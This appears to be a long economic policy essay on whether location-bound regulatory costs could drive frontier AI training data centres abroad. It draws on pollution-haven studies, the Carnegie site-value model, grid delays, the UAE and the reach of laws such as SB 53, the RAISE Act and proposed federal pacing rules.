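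The Senate's permitting bill of November 2026 could shorten the wait for electricity, but a county could still block a data centre by refusing to rezone the land, since zoning remains largely a local matter. More power lines could make such refusals less harmful to developers by giving them more sites to choose from.

### Factories and strict pollution rules

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades by comparing American counties under the Clean Air Act. A county that fails a federal air-quality standard has to impose stricter rules on new polluting plants. Its neighbour may meet the standard and face lighter rules, though both share the same national laws, currency and customers. Whether a county meets the standard also helps determine how many gas turbines a data centre can install there.

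Becker and Henderson (2000), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries*, found that failing to meet the ozone standard reduced a county's number of new plants in polluting industries by 26 to 45%. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, found that over the first 15 years of the rules, polluting factories in counties under stricter regulation lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output relative to those elsewhere.

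Greenstone's totals are not national losses, because the comparison counts a factory that closes in one county and reopens in another twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. The results show that companies will choose a different county to avoid a strict rule, but they are weaker evidence of whether companies leave the United States.

*US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) tested whether environmental rules push American multinational companies to expand abroad. Those subject to the stricter air rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%, with no sign that they favoured developing countries. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) measured the effect through trade. When an industry's cost of controlling pollution rose by 1%, its net imports rose by about 0.2% from Mexico and 0.4% from Canada.

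These estimates measure different things, so dividing 5% by 45% does not give the chance that a company will go abroad. Still, the response within the country looks several times larger. An average across industries can also hide the ones that move easily. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) found that stricter rules had larger effects on trade in industries that were less tied to a place. Training is loosely tied to place in some respects, since it needs no local customers and its product can be sent as a file, but a data centre is hard to move once its equipment and power connection are installed.

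### How bans, delays and moderate costs differ

A ban can move computing across a border because paying more does not get around it. Chinese developers had good reasons to train at home, including cheap power and easy access to user data, but they could not legally get the best Nvidia chips there at any price. Even so, they did not go far when a nearby country had suitable sites. How much computing leaves also depends on enforcement and on whether the ban applies to a place or follows the company. Some Bitcoin miners, for example, stayed in China despite a ban.

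A delay has a weaker effect, because a developer weighs it against the delays at other sites. A refusal in one county delays a project by only a few months if the next county has power and is willing to host it, and American developers have so far usually found a way to stay nearby. Going abroad would make sense only if most American sites became slower than the foreign ones. Grid queues have not slowed American sites that much, and the Stargate UK pause shows that a site abroad can stall too.

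A moderate cost matters most when two places are otherwise nearly equal. A 6% tax on servers may determine the choice between Virginia and Ohio, where chips, law and currency are the same. It would matter less in a choice between Ohio and Abu Dhabi, which differ in many other ways, including time to power, chip supply and risk of attack.

In almost every case, new projects moved more readily than existing ones. Singapore's old data centres stayed open, and the American rules on factories most clearly affected where companies built new plants. Only the miners moved working machines in large numbers. A developer already running a gigawatt campus would probably keep it and build the next one elsewhere, so a rule that drives training abroad might have little visible effect for two or three years.

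## What a location is worth in money

A developer planning its next cluster can put a price on each possible location, and several research groups have published models for doing this. The models differ on how much location matters, mainly because some leave out the cost of the chips and others leave out construction time.

### Which costs depend on the place

Most of an AI data centre's capital cost is equipment that costs about the same everywhere. In their Carnegie study, Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that chips, servers and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the total, but use about 70% in their own model. Local conditions mostly affect the remaining 20 to 30%, which pays for construction, cooling, electrical equipment and land. Land is about 1% of the total. If all these local items cost a fifth less in one country, the capital cost of a site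 there would be 4 to 6% lower.

Computing equipment takes an even larger share of the yearly cost because it wears out or becomes obsolete sooner than the building. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW site owned by an American hyperscaler costs about $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion in total. To turn a purchase price into a yearly cost, its analysts multiply it by a factor that covers both replacement and the return on the money tied up. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings. If computing equipment is 70% of the capital cost, its share of the yearly capital cost is:

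(0.70 × 0.24) ÷ (0.70 × 0.24 + 0.30 × 0.13) ≈ 81%

Electricity adds much less. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and equipment running at 71% of its full power:

1,000 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 per MWh ≈ $590 million a year

Electricity makes up 7% of the total. The working life of the chips matters far more. The site would cost about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven, a difference of ten times the electricity bill. Free electricity would therefore be worth less to a developer than a modest extension of the life of its chips, and that life doesn't depend on the country.

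Cheap buildings and power are also worth little without good chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares 400 MW sites in the two countries over three years. Construction costs $4 billion in the United States and $2.4 billion in China, and electricity costs just under $600 million and about $350 million, respectively. With servers and staff included, the American site costs about $10.4 billion and a Chinese site with Huawei machines about $6.9 billion. But the Huawei machines use so much more power per unit of computing that the Chinese site does only about half as much training work, which makes each unit about 30% more expensive in China. A reader pointed out that ChinaTalk also seems to have underestimated the price of servers. If servers cost proportionally more in both countries, China's savings on buildings would matter less and the gap would widen.

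### The Carnegie model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate what a data centre is worth to its owner in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their measure is life-cycle value, the present value of a site's expected revenue minus its costs.

The model covers twelve years of a new 100 MW site with Nvidia Blackwell chips. The owner is a hyperscaler that pays from its own cash and replaces the chips every four years. It rents out each chip for $10 an hour at first, with 70% of capacity in use, and the price falls as newer chips appear. The model subtracts the costs of equipment, construction, electricity, maintenance, staff and tax. It discounts future sums by 6% a year after inflation, then adds a final value for the site of eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and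 depreciation. It values a site that waits for the grid and one that starts on its own gas turbines or engines, then averages the two results. The American site is worth about $10 billion.

The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose if one condition changed.

| Change at the American site | Loss ($ million) | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | 877 | 8.8% |
| Opening 12 months late | 543 | 5.4% |
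| Opening 6 months late | 353 | 3.5% |
| Opening 3 months late | 178 | 1.8% |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 | 4.4% |
| Electricity price rises by half | 221 | 2.2% |
| State tax incentives end | 338 | 3.4% |
| 20% tariff on servers, 60% of it passed on to buyers | 172 | 1.7% |
| Cost of on-site turbines doubles | 168 | 1.7% |
| Immediate tax deduction for equipment ends | 61 | 0.6% |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 | 0.6% |
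| 5% tariff on servers, 60% of it passed on to buyers | 43 | 0.4% |
| Natural gas price doubles | 20 | 0.2% |

The cost of delay comes almost entirely from discounting. If everything the site will earn and spend moves back by a year, its value falls by one year's discount:

$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) ≈ $566 million

This is close to the model's $543 million. The model discounts by whole years, which makes its estimates for shorter delays less reliable. An extra month of delay can even raise the site's value in the model if it pushes chip purchases into the next year.

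The Carnegie researchers conclude that time to power matters most. That is true of the changes in their table, which include a doubling of the electricity price, but price gaps between countries can be larger. They note that industrial electricity costs about three times as much in Britain as in the United States. Tripling the American price would cost the owner about $880 million, while Britain's roughly ten months of extra construction time would cost less than $543 million. So on the model's figures, expensive power is the larger handicap for Britain, and time matters most when a developer compares places where electricity is cheap. This makes OpenAI's complaint about energy costs when it paused Stargate UK look more reasonable.

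### How long it takes to build

The ranking of countries depends heavily on estimates of time to power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues measure this from a project's announcement, or the start of construction, until the first chips run. They leave out the search for a site and early permits, and assume another year to reach full capacity. Their estimate for most of the ten countries is between two and three years. The last column of the table, based on figures from the International Energy Agency and local reporting, gives the wait for a grid connection alone.

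| Country | Time to first operation | Wait for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | – |
| United States | 24 months | 1–3 years, up to 7 in Northern Virginia |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 months | – |
| Germany | 42 months | Up to 7 years |

A site that generates its own power can open before it is connected to the grid, so the British and German totals are shorter than the longest waits for a connection. The wait can be up to ten years in the Netherlands, more than five in the region around Tokyo, and three to five in Spain.

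The American estimate has the best evidence behind it. The researchers used 20 sites in Epoch AI's database, where projects with on-site power took an average of 13 months and projects on the grid took 25. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues have grown since and the database may over-represent unusually fast projects. The average of the two is 24 months. For the Indian grid, they relied mainly on two projects by one company, Colt, which took about three and a half years each, and estimated 39 months.

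The Emirati figure is based largely on Stargate UAE, which has not opened. Twenty-two months from its announcement is March 2027, a date the project could still meet. The researchers have moderate to low confidence in every estimate outside the United States, and a two-month difference between the UAE and the United States is well within the likely error.

### The ranking, and the effect of war

The UAE ranks first, with a life-cycle value about 3.5% higher than that of the United States, or about $350 million for a 100 MW site. The United States is second, Finland and Canada are next, India is fifth and Germany is last. The UAE's lead is worth about as much as a typical American state's tax incentives.

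A two-month head start explains only about a third of that lead, since even a three-month delay costs only 1.8%. Taxes and construction costs presumably explain most of the rest. The order of the top two therefore depends less on speed than Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest, although speed does affect the places below. The United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, if its projects took a year longer, and would overtake the UAE if they were nine months faster. India would rise to second if its projects were a year faster. The ranking also leaves out a planned Indian tax holiday for foreign companies, which could lift India above the United States even if building times stayed the same.

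The baseline figures exclude the war with Iran, but two further scenarios for the UAE include it. In the first, the war delays the site by six months, adds 10% to the cost of everything except computing equipment, and requires insurance at 0.5% of capital cost a year. This puts the UAE 1.7% behind the United States. In the second, the delay is a year, the extra cost is 20% and insurance is 1%, which puts the UAE 7.8% behind and in sixth place. Roughly half of the loss in the second scenario comes from delay and the rest from insurance and construction.

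The second scenario may assume too low an insurance rate. The Carnegie study also cites an estimate that Gulf war insurance rose to 5% of the insured value after the fighting began, five times the assumed rate. A 100 MW site costs about $4.4 billion at Epoch AI's average price, so full cover at 5% would cost $220 million a year, nearly four times the electricity bill of such a site in the United States. At that price, an owner would probably insure only part of the site.

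### Why other studies disagree

*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that building and running a 100 MW site costs about the same in the UAE as in the United States. Construction is cheaper in the UAE, but energy is cheaper in the United States. GovAI calls its estimates provisional, partly because nobody had yet built a site of that size in the UAE. Its model also leaves out differences in how long it takes to connect a large site to the grid. If the totals are right, American companies are interested in the UAE for reasons other than lower building and running costs, such as subsidies, business opportunities or a hedge against delays at home.

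The two results are closer than they look, because a 3.5% lead in life-cycle value is small compared with the uncertainty in either model, and the Carnegie researchers also say that the UAE has no substantial cost advantage.

Whether American electricity is cheaper than Emirati electricity depends on which American price a study uses. *Datacenters in the Desert* (2025), a study of the cost of running finished models, gives 7.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for the UAE and 10.9 for Texas. The Carnegie model assumes 7.5 cents for the United States, slightly below that Emirati price. A 100 MW site uses about 709 gigawatt-hours a year on Epoch AI's assumptions, so the 3.2-cent gap between Texas and the UAE is worth $23 million, less than 3% of the site's yearly cost. But *Datacenters in the Desert* puts the German price at 32.3 cents, three times the Texan one. At that ratio, the expensive electricity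 would cost a German site about as much as opening 18 months late.

The consulting firm McKinsey finds much larger cost differences between locations because it leaves out the chips. It compares data centres where the owner provides the building, power and cooling and tenants bring their own servers. In Beijing or Shanghai, such a site costs about $200 over its life for each megawatt-hour of electricity it uses. In London it costs almost $380, and Northern Virginia, Singapore and northern Sweden fall in between. More expensive electricity accounts for nearly 60% of the gap between London and China.

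On these figures London costs 90% more than China. But the gap of $180 per megawatt-hour comes to about $128 million a year for the 709 gigawatt-hours above, which is 15% of the $850 million that a 100 MW site costs with its chips, at Epoch AI's rate. McKinsey adds that weaker chips can reverse China's advantage, that rents vary less between places than costs do, and that developers often value a shorter schedule more than a lower cost.

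The same correction applies to *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the best sites for the world's new data centres in 2030. It priced construction in more than 4,000 regions and checked each for electricity, water, fibre and land. Moving sites to the best regions, mostly in Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula, cut construction costs by 44 to 47%. These costs don't include servers or chips. Buildings account for about 19% of the yearly capital cost in the calculation above, so a 45% saving on them would cut that cost by 8 to 9%.

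Qu and colleagues also estimate that such moves could bring online more than 95% of the data centres that would otherwise be waiting for a grid connection in 2030. That may be worth more to developers than the savings on construction. But their plan is the best one for the world as a whole, and no government or company could carry it out. Their model accounts for the risk of investing in each country but not for limits on where American chips may go.

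The most independent support for Carnegie's emphasis on speed comes from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), a study of sites within the United States. It compares a grid connection with three off-grid supplies: gas turbines and two designs of solar panels with batteries. To the cost of each kilowatt-hour, it adds the value of the computing lost while waiting for power. With this adjustment, the more efficient solar design goes from rarely being the cheapest option to being the cheapest in 85% of American locations, or 55% if gas plants can be built faster.

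Developers would accept a high price for speed. The more efficient solar design saves 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 18%, over the other, which implies a cost of about 41 cents, five times the average price in Epoch AI's model. This suggests that a slow grid can do only limited harm to American sites, because a developer can pay for its own power supply instead of leaving the country. That option depends on the availability of permits, land and batteries, and on the value of an hour of computing.

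### How much depends on the price of computing

The Carnegie results depend heavily on the assumed price of $10 per chip-hour. A 5% rise in revenue raises life-cycle value by 8.5% because costs stay the same, so a difference of about 2% in revenue would cancel out the UAE's lead over the United States.

The hourly price also determines whether a delay costs more than a higher electricity bill. A year's delay costs a fixed share of the site's life-cycle value, while the higher bill costs the same amount however much the site earns. The two costs are equal, at $441 million, when the life-cycle value is about $8.1 billion. If a fall in revenue lowers that value in the same proportion as a rise increases it, the break-even price is about $8.90 an hour.

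A price that low is quite plausible. In May 2026 the cheapest advertised rate was $10.50, but large customers with multi-year contracts usually pay less. In the Carnegie model, a site at first earns nearly $200 million a month, or almost $24 million per megawatt a year. Pandey and colleagues' estimate of the cost of delay, described earlier, implies at least $10 million per megawatt a year. Hyperscalers can charge more than small cloud companies, which may explain part of the difference between the estimates. If the true figure is nearer to the lower estimate, expensive electricity would harm a site more than a year's delay would.

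Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a site earns the same revenue in every country. They checked this against the prices that Google and Amazon charged for older Nvidia chips in January 2026. Prices in most countries were within 10% of each other, but those in South Korea were 23% higher. A 10% difference in revenue would shift a site's value by about 17%, more than enough to change the order of the top five. The assumption is a serious problem for a company that rents out computing to local customers, but it matters less for training, because a developer can sell the finished model anywhere.

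### What a frontier developer would add

A 100 MW site is about an eighth the size of Abilene. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the results would be similar for a gigawatt, since most costs grow in proportion to the number of chips. That is reasonable for costs but less so for time. On-site power works well for a few hundred megawatts but becomes harder beyond that, so a frontier site would depend more on the grid. A 720 MW data centre in Northumberland, in north-east England, is due to open in 2030 and reach full size only in 2036, according to permit documents.

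The size of a site also affects whether its owner can get enough chips. The Carnegie model assumes that an owner can buy them in any of the ten countries. For the UAE, though, SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* describes an import quota of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and 400,000 for American companies. A 100 MW site needs about 48,000 Blackwell chips, well within the American share. A gigawatt site needs about 480,000, more than American companies could import in a year, and the model doesn't include the cost of that delay.

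The model also leaves out the risk that an AI model's weights are stolen. At a gigawatt, the UAE's lead would be worth about $3.5 billion. If a theft would cost a developer $50 billion, about what Anthropic would earn in a year at its May 2026 rate, a seven-percentage-point increase in the chance of theft over the life of the site from building in the UAE would erase that lead. The true difference in risk could be higher or lower.

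The last omission is the profit a developer loses if it finishes a model late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discuss this loss as one reason delays are so expensive, but their figures value each chip only at its rental price. Suppose a six-month delay at a gigawatt site cost a developer with $50 billion of yearly revenue a tenth of its sales during those months. It would lose $2.5 billion in revenue, on top of the roughly $3.5 billion they estimate for such a delay. The total could then be up to 70% higher than their estimate.

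However, a late site does not always delay a model. Developers now have several large sites, so they can move the run to an older one or send the waiting chips to another building. The extra loss is largest for a developer whose next model needs more chips than any of its existing sites can hold.

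## How large a regulatory cost would have to be

A developer that moves its training abroad escapes only location-bound regulatory costs, so only those costs are a reason to move. Zoning, air permits and state sales taxes are location-bound because they apply to the site. Other rules apply to the company that makes the model, wherever its chips are, or to the sale of the model in a particular market.

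### What the rules attach to

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers with revenue above $500 million a year have extra duties. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 has no wording about activity within California, so a San Francisco company would presumably have the same duties whether it trained in Texas or Abu Dhabi. The company also could not easily stay under the threshold, because a 1 GW site full of Blackwell chips running at a third of peak speed would pass 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

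New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, an insurance research institute. It applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in the state, so the training site matters in one narrow case. If Anthropic trained a model at Lake Mariner, in New York, and used it only internally and outside the state, the act would cover it, but it might not cover the same model trained in Indiana. Once a company offers a model to New Yorkers, the act applies wherever the model was trained.

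The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists these duties as documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and compliance with copyright, with more for models that pose systemic risk. The threshold for the extra duties is 10²⁵ operations, which DLA Piper points out is a tenth of California's. The duties apply to companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they trained it, so a developer could not avoid them by moving its training runs.

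The most detailed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo 2026), it would mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and the very largest to hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. Training runs themselves would not need a license. The bill's title refers to AI development in "interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests that an American company could not avoid it by training abroad.

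Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed stricter rules at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlines a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) quotes the other parts, which include mandatory outside testing, evaluators who work inside the company, and a government power to block a release or a training run. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. These rules would all apply to companies, and none mentions a site.

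| Rule | Status | Attaches to | Would training abroad escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Law | Company | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Law from January 2027 | Company, if it develops, deploys or operates the model in New York | Only for a model it never uses in New York |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | In force | Sale in the EU | No |
| FRONTIER Act, United States | Bill | Company | Probably not |
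| Amodei's proposal | Outline | Company | Probably not |
| Licence for each training run | Hypothetical | Company or site, depending on the wording | Only if it covers just the runs on national territory |
| Zoning, air permits, state sales tax | In force | Site | Yes |

State laws on AI models are therefore a poor reason to move a data centre even within the United States. A House draft from June 2026 would have overridden them for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that a federal standard could follow once Democrats control both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Whichever approach prevails, the rules that depend on location would hardly change.

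### The argument that rules will drive training abroad

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to set up safety programmes before training any model using at least $100 million of computing power, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so developers could not avoid it by moving away. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after heavy lobbying (MultiState, 2025). In April 2026, OpenAI named regulation as one reason for pausing Stargate UK.

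The argument is stronger for training than for most industries, because little ties a run to one place. Developers rent much of their computing, so they can sign the next lease in another country without selling anything. Chinese companies moved large runs to South-East Asia within about three years, once they had a strong enough reason. A licence could also do more harm than its fee suggests, because lenders might not finance a $44 billion site if an agency could refuse permission for the work it was built for. A data centre built abroad would stay there for a decade or more, so repealing the rule later would not bring it back.

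Wiener's reply answers much of this. A rule that applies to a company wherever it trains gives it no reason to move its chips, however burdensome the rule is. SB 1047 also could not have driven the largest runs out of California, because they were already elsewhere, in Iowa and later in Tennessee and Texas. To escape a rule on companies, a developer would have to leave the country, and it would still depend on American chips.

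This reply does not address another objection, that a rule might let a foreign rival catch up even if every site stays where it is. Amodei accepts part of this objection: he rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

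The best closed American models may have only a small lead. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind them. A four-month delay would erase the lead at the low estimate and halve it at the high one. But this loss would appear in a count of models by the developer's nationality, and moving an American data centre to Canada would not prevent it.

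American developers do not sound ready to leave. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had already dissented. Agreeing required nothing of the three, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the detailed proposals.

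### The break-even condition

A developer should move if the following is true:

Location-bound cost > value lost while rebuilding + higher running costs + security losses + home-country penalties − savings

Each term is a present value over the life of one site with 1 GW of IT power. Multiplying the Carnegie figures for a 100 MW site by ten gives a life-cycle value of about $100 billion, a cost of $5.4 billion for a year's delay, and $1.8 billion for a three-month delay. This assumes that the figures scale in proportion to power, which is a safer assumption for costs than for connection times, and the extra time a gigawatt site needs to connect may differ by country.

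Some regulatory costs recur every year. At the Carnegie model's discount rate of 6% over twelve years, a cost of $1 a year has a present value of:

(1 − 1.06⁻¹²) ÷ 0.06 ≈ $8.40

For a site that nobody has started building, the value lost while rebuilding comes only from the difference in time to power. The Carnegie life-cycle values already include that difference, along with running costs, taxes and construction costs. The table compares an identical site elsewhere with an American one. The ranges in the last two rows follow from the Carnegie ranking. A year's delay would drop the United States below Finland, Canada and India, so each must be less than $5.4 billion behind it now. The other five countries would still be behind, so their gaps must be larger.

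| Where the next site goes | Modelled value against an American site |
|---|---|
| UAE, without the war | $3.5 billion higher |
| UAE, short war | $1.7 billion lower |
| UAE, long war | $7.8 billion lower |
| Finland, Canada or India | Up to $5.4 billion lower |
| France, Australia, South Korea, Britain or Germany | More than $5.4 billion lower |

These values leave out security and any penalty at home for building abroad. At the $50 billion loss assumed earlier for a theft of model weights, each extra percentage point of risk adds $0.5 billion to the expected cost. President Trump has threatened a penalty without naming a rate. A 5% tax on the cost of a foreign site would come to $2.2 billion per gigawatt.

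### What the Emirati lead reveals

Taken literally, the first row of the table implies that American developers should have preferred the UAE before the war even if the United States had no AI rules. OpenAI agreed to use one large campus there, but developers mostly stayed, and all of the largest operating sites are in the United States. If the model is right, something it leaves out was worth at least $3.5 billion a gigawatt to the companies that stayed.

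The size of the regulatory cost needed to move training to the UAE depends on what has kept developers out. If they were worried about theft or attack, that worry would probably persist, and the cost of a new American rule would have to outweigh it. If they simply could not import enough chips, the US government could lower that barrier at any time, and a modest American rule combined with generous export licences might move a good deal of training. Chip licences were probably the tighter limit at first, since the agreement that opened the UAE to large shipments dates only from May 2025, when developers had already committed to sites such as Abilene and New Carlisle. Since February 2026 the war has given them a separate reason to stay away.

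The model may also be wrong about a lead this small. The test therefore gives a rough lower limit for the missing factors but no upper limit, and it applies only to companies that were free to choose a site.

### Three cases for the next site

The cost that would change a developer's decision depends on the alternative the developer is considering. The table covers three cases. The first column of figures gives the present value a location-bound cost would have to reach. The second converts it to a yearly cost, and the third gives the yearly cost as a share of the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates for running a 1 GW site for a year.

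| Case | Assumptions | Cost needed per gigawatt | Per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A friendly country where a site is worth 1% less; no extra theft risk; no penalty | $1.0 billion | $0.12 billion | 1.4% |
| Middle | A friendly country where a site is worth 2.7% less; 2 points more theft risk; 5% penalty | $5.9 billion | $0.7 billion | 8% |
| High | The UAE in a long war; 10 points more theft risk; 10% penalty | $17.2 billion | $2 billion | 24% |

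The assumptions about theft and penalties are guesses, and the 2.7% is the middle of the range for Finland, Canada and India. In the low case, the developer is almost indifferent between two places. Few real choices are that close, because a large site abroad also needs a utility willing to supply it, builders, and permission to import several hundred thousand chips.

### Paperwork

Official estimates of what developers would pay to comply with these laws are hard to find. In its fiscal analysis of SB 53, the California Legislature estimates that the law would cost the state's Department of Justice low millions of dollars a year. According to BillTrack50, the law's civil penalties go up to $1 million. Running a 1 GW site for an hour costs about the same.

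For a generous estimate of the developer's side, suppose that compliance took 100 people at $1 million each. That is a realistic number for a company that takes the work seriously. More than 100 Anthropic staff were moving to safety, security and safeguards work in November, on top of dozens who had moved already, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports. It would cost:

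$100 million ÷ $8.5 billion ≈ 1.2% of the site's yearly cost

$100 million × 8.4 ≈ $840 million over the site's life

Under the laws described above, almost none of this cost is tied to location. Even if all of it were, it would fall just short of the low case and reach a seventh of the middle one. The work is also mostly the same however many sites a company has, so a developer with 3 GW would spread the cost over all three gigawatts, at about $280 million each. In the middle case, a rule would have to require about 700 staff per gigawatt before the developer had a reason to move.

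A government could also offset the cost of the paperwork by approving data centres sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments offer data centres a faster review in return for meeting conditions, such as using clean energy or investing in the grid, and argue that a real saving in time would give governments room to bargain. The same exchange would work for safety rules. Approval three months sooner would be worth $1.8 billion to the owner of a 1 GW site, more than twice the lifetime cost of the 100 staff.

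### A three-month wait

The price of a three-month wait depends on what the chips do in the meantime. The Carnegie figure of $1.8 billion applies to a site that opens three months late, with its chips bought later too. It doesn't fit a finished site whose owner has already paid for the chips. If those chips stood idle, the owner would waste a quarter of the year's costs other than electricity:

($8.5 billion − $0.6 billion) ÷ 4 ≈ $2 billion

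At the rental price in the Carnegie model, the owner would also have lost nearly $6 billion of revenue, so idle chips could cost more than $1.8 billion. If such a stop happened every year, even the $2 billion would add up to about $17 billion over the life of the site, as much as the high case requires.

Nobody has proposed a wait of this kind. Under Amodei's version, the developer could keep training, selling and doing research, but could not use its newest model to speed up that research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) points out that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. The chips would stay busy, so the direct cost would be close to zero.

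Developers could also keep using their chips under stricter proposals. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes having an auditor check how companies divide their computing and capping the share used to make models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. If a developer recovered nine tenths of the value of its chips by reallocating them, a three-month restriction every year would cost about $1.7 billion over the life of a gigawatt site, still well below the middle case.

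The indirect cost could be larger. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, who works there, estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are very uncertain. In the earlier example, a developer that loses a tenth of its sales while its model is late would lose $1.25 billion in sales over a three-month wait.

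But rivals would gain only if the rule did not apply to them. A federal law would bind every American developer, even those that moved their chips abroad. The wait would depend on where a run took place if a country imposed it on every large run within its borders, whoever owned the model, but not on its own companies' runs abroad.

Anthropic has accepted some delay voluntarily. It postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on better ones. Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Leaving a gigawatt of chips idle for six weeks would have wasted about $0.9 billion, but the chips were not idle because other research continued. In Lifland's model, the resulting delay to dangerous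 capabilities is only two or three days. Anthropic may expect to benefit if others follow, so its choice is weak evidence about what a reluctant competitor would tolerate.

### A year's delay to new sites

Delays to construction are the most plausible way for rules to move training, because they are location-bound by nature. A national moratorium, a slow federal licence for large sites or a long freeze on grid connections would each attach to the place. A year's delay would cost $5.4 billion a gigawatt, only slightly less than the middle case needs. Converting the three cases into time with the same discount rate gives the length of delay at which a developer would be indifferent:

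| Case | Delay to all suitable American sites |
|---|---|
| Low | 2 months |
| Middle | About a year |
| High | A little over 3 years |

The delay has to affect every American site that would suit the developer. If only one state is slow, the developer can go to another, as companies have done so far. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite reports that developers are already turning from Germany to Belgium because of the German grid backlog. But those countries share a market and most of their rules on AI models, so that move costs a developer much less than one from Ohio to Abu Dhabi would.

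The cost of a late permit could rise. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a developer waiting for a permit has little money tied up in them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect this to change if more operators sign long-term contracts with fixed delivery dates or make their own chips. A late permit would then leave finished chips in a warehouse, and the delay would cost closer to what an idle site does.

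### A ban

A lasting ban on large training runs within a country would cost a developer more than any of the three thresholds. The data centres would keep most of their value, because they could still run finished models for users, but the developer would lose its next model. If its sales of $50 billion a year fell by a quarter for two years as rivals moved ahead, it would lose $25 billion in sales, more than the $17 billion in the high case.

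Even so, an American ban would probably push less training abroad than the chip restrictions pushed out of China. A foreign government imposed those restrictions, and Beijing did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The US government would control both the ban and the export licences for the chips, so it would have little reason to forbid a run in Texas and then approve half a million chips for the same run in the Gulf. If the ban applied to American companies everywhere, they could not avoid it by moving only their chips.

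According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential draft law that Anthropic wrote and Politico obtained would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The closest thing so far to a ban on an American developer was the June 2026 order against Anthropic's two best models. Parekh says it kept them off the market for twenty days. At its May revenue rate, Anthropic's total sales over twenty days would be about $2.6 billion, so the order cost the company less than that. Training the models abroad would not have reduced the loss.

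### Working sites and the next one

A developer with a working site would need a much larger reason to leave. Suppose it shut a 1 GW site and waited two years for a replacement abroad, and could somehow ship and reuse all its chips without loss. It would still have to pay again for everything that cannot move, which is about 30% of the original cost:

Delay: $100 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06²) ≈ $11 billion

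Buildings and power equipment: 30% × $44 billion ≈ $13 billion

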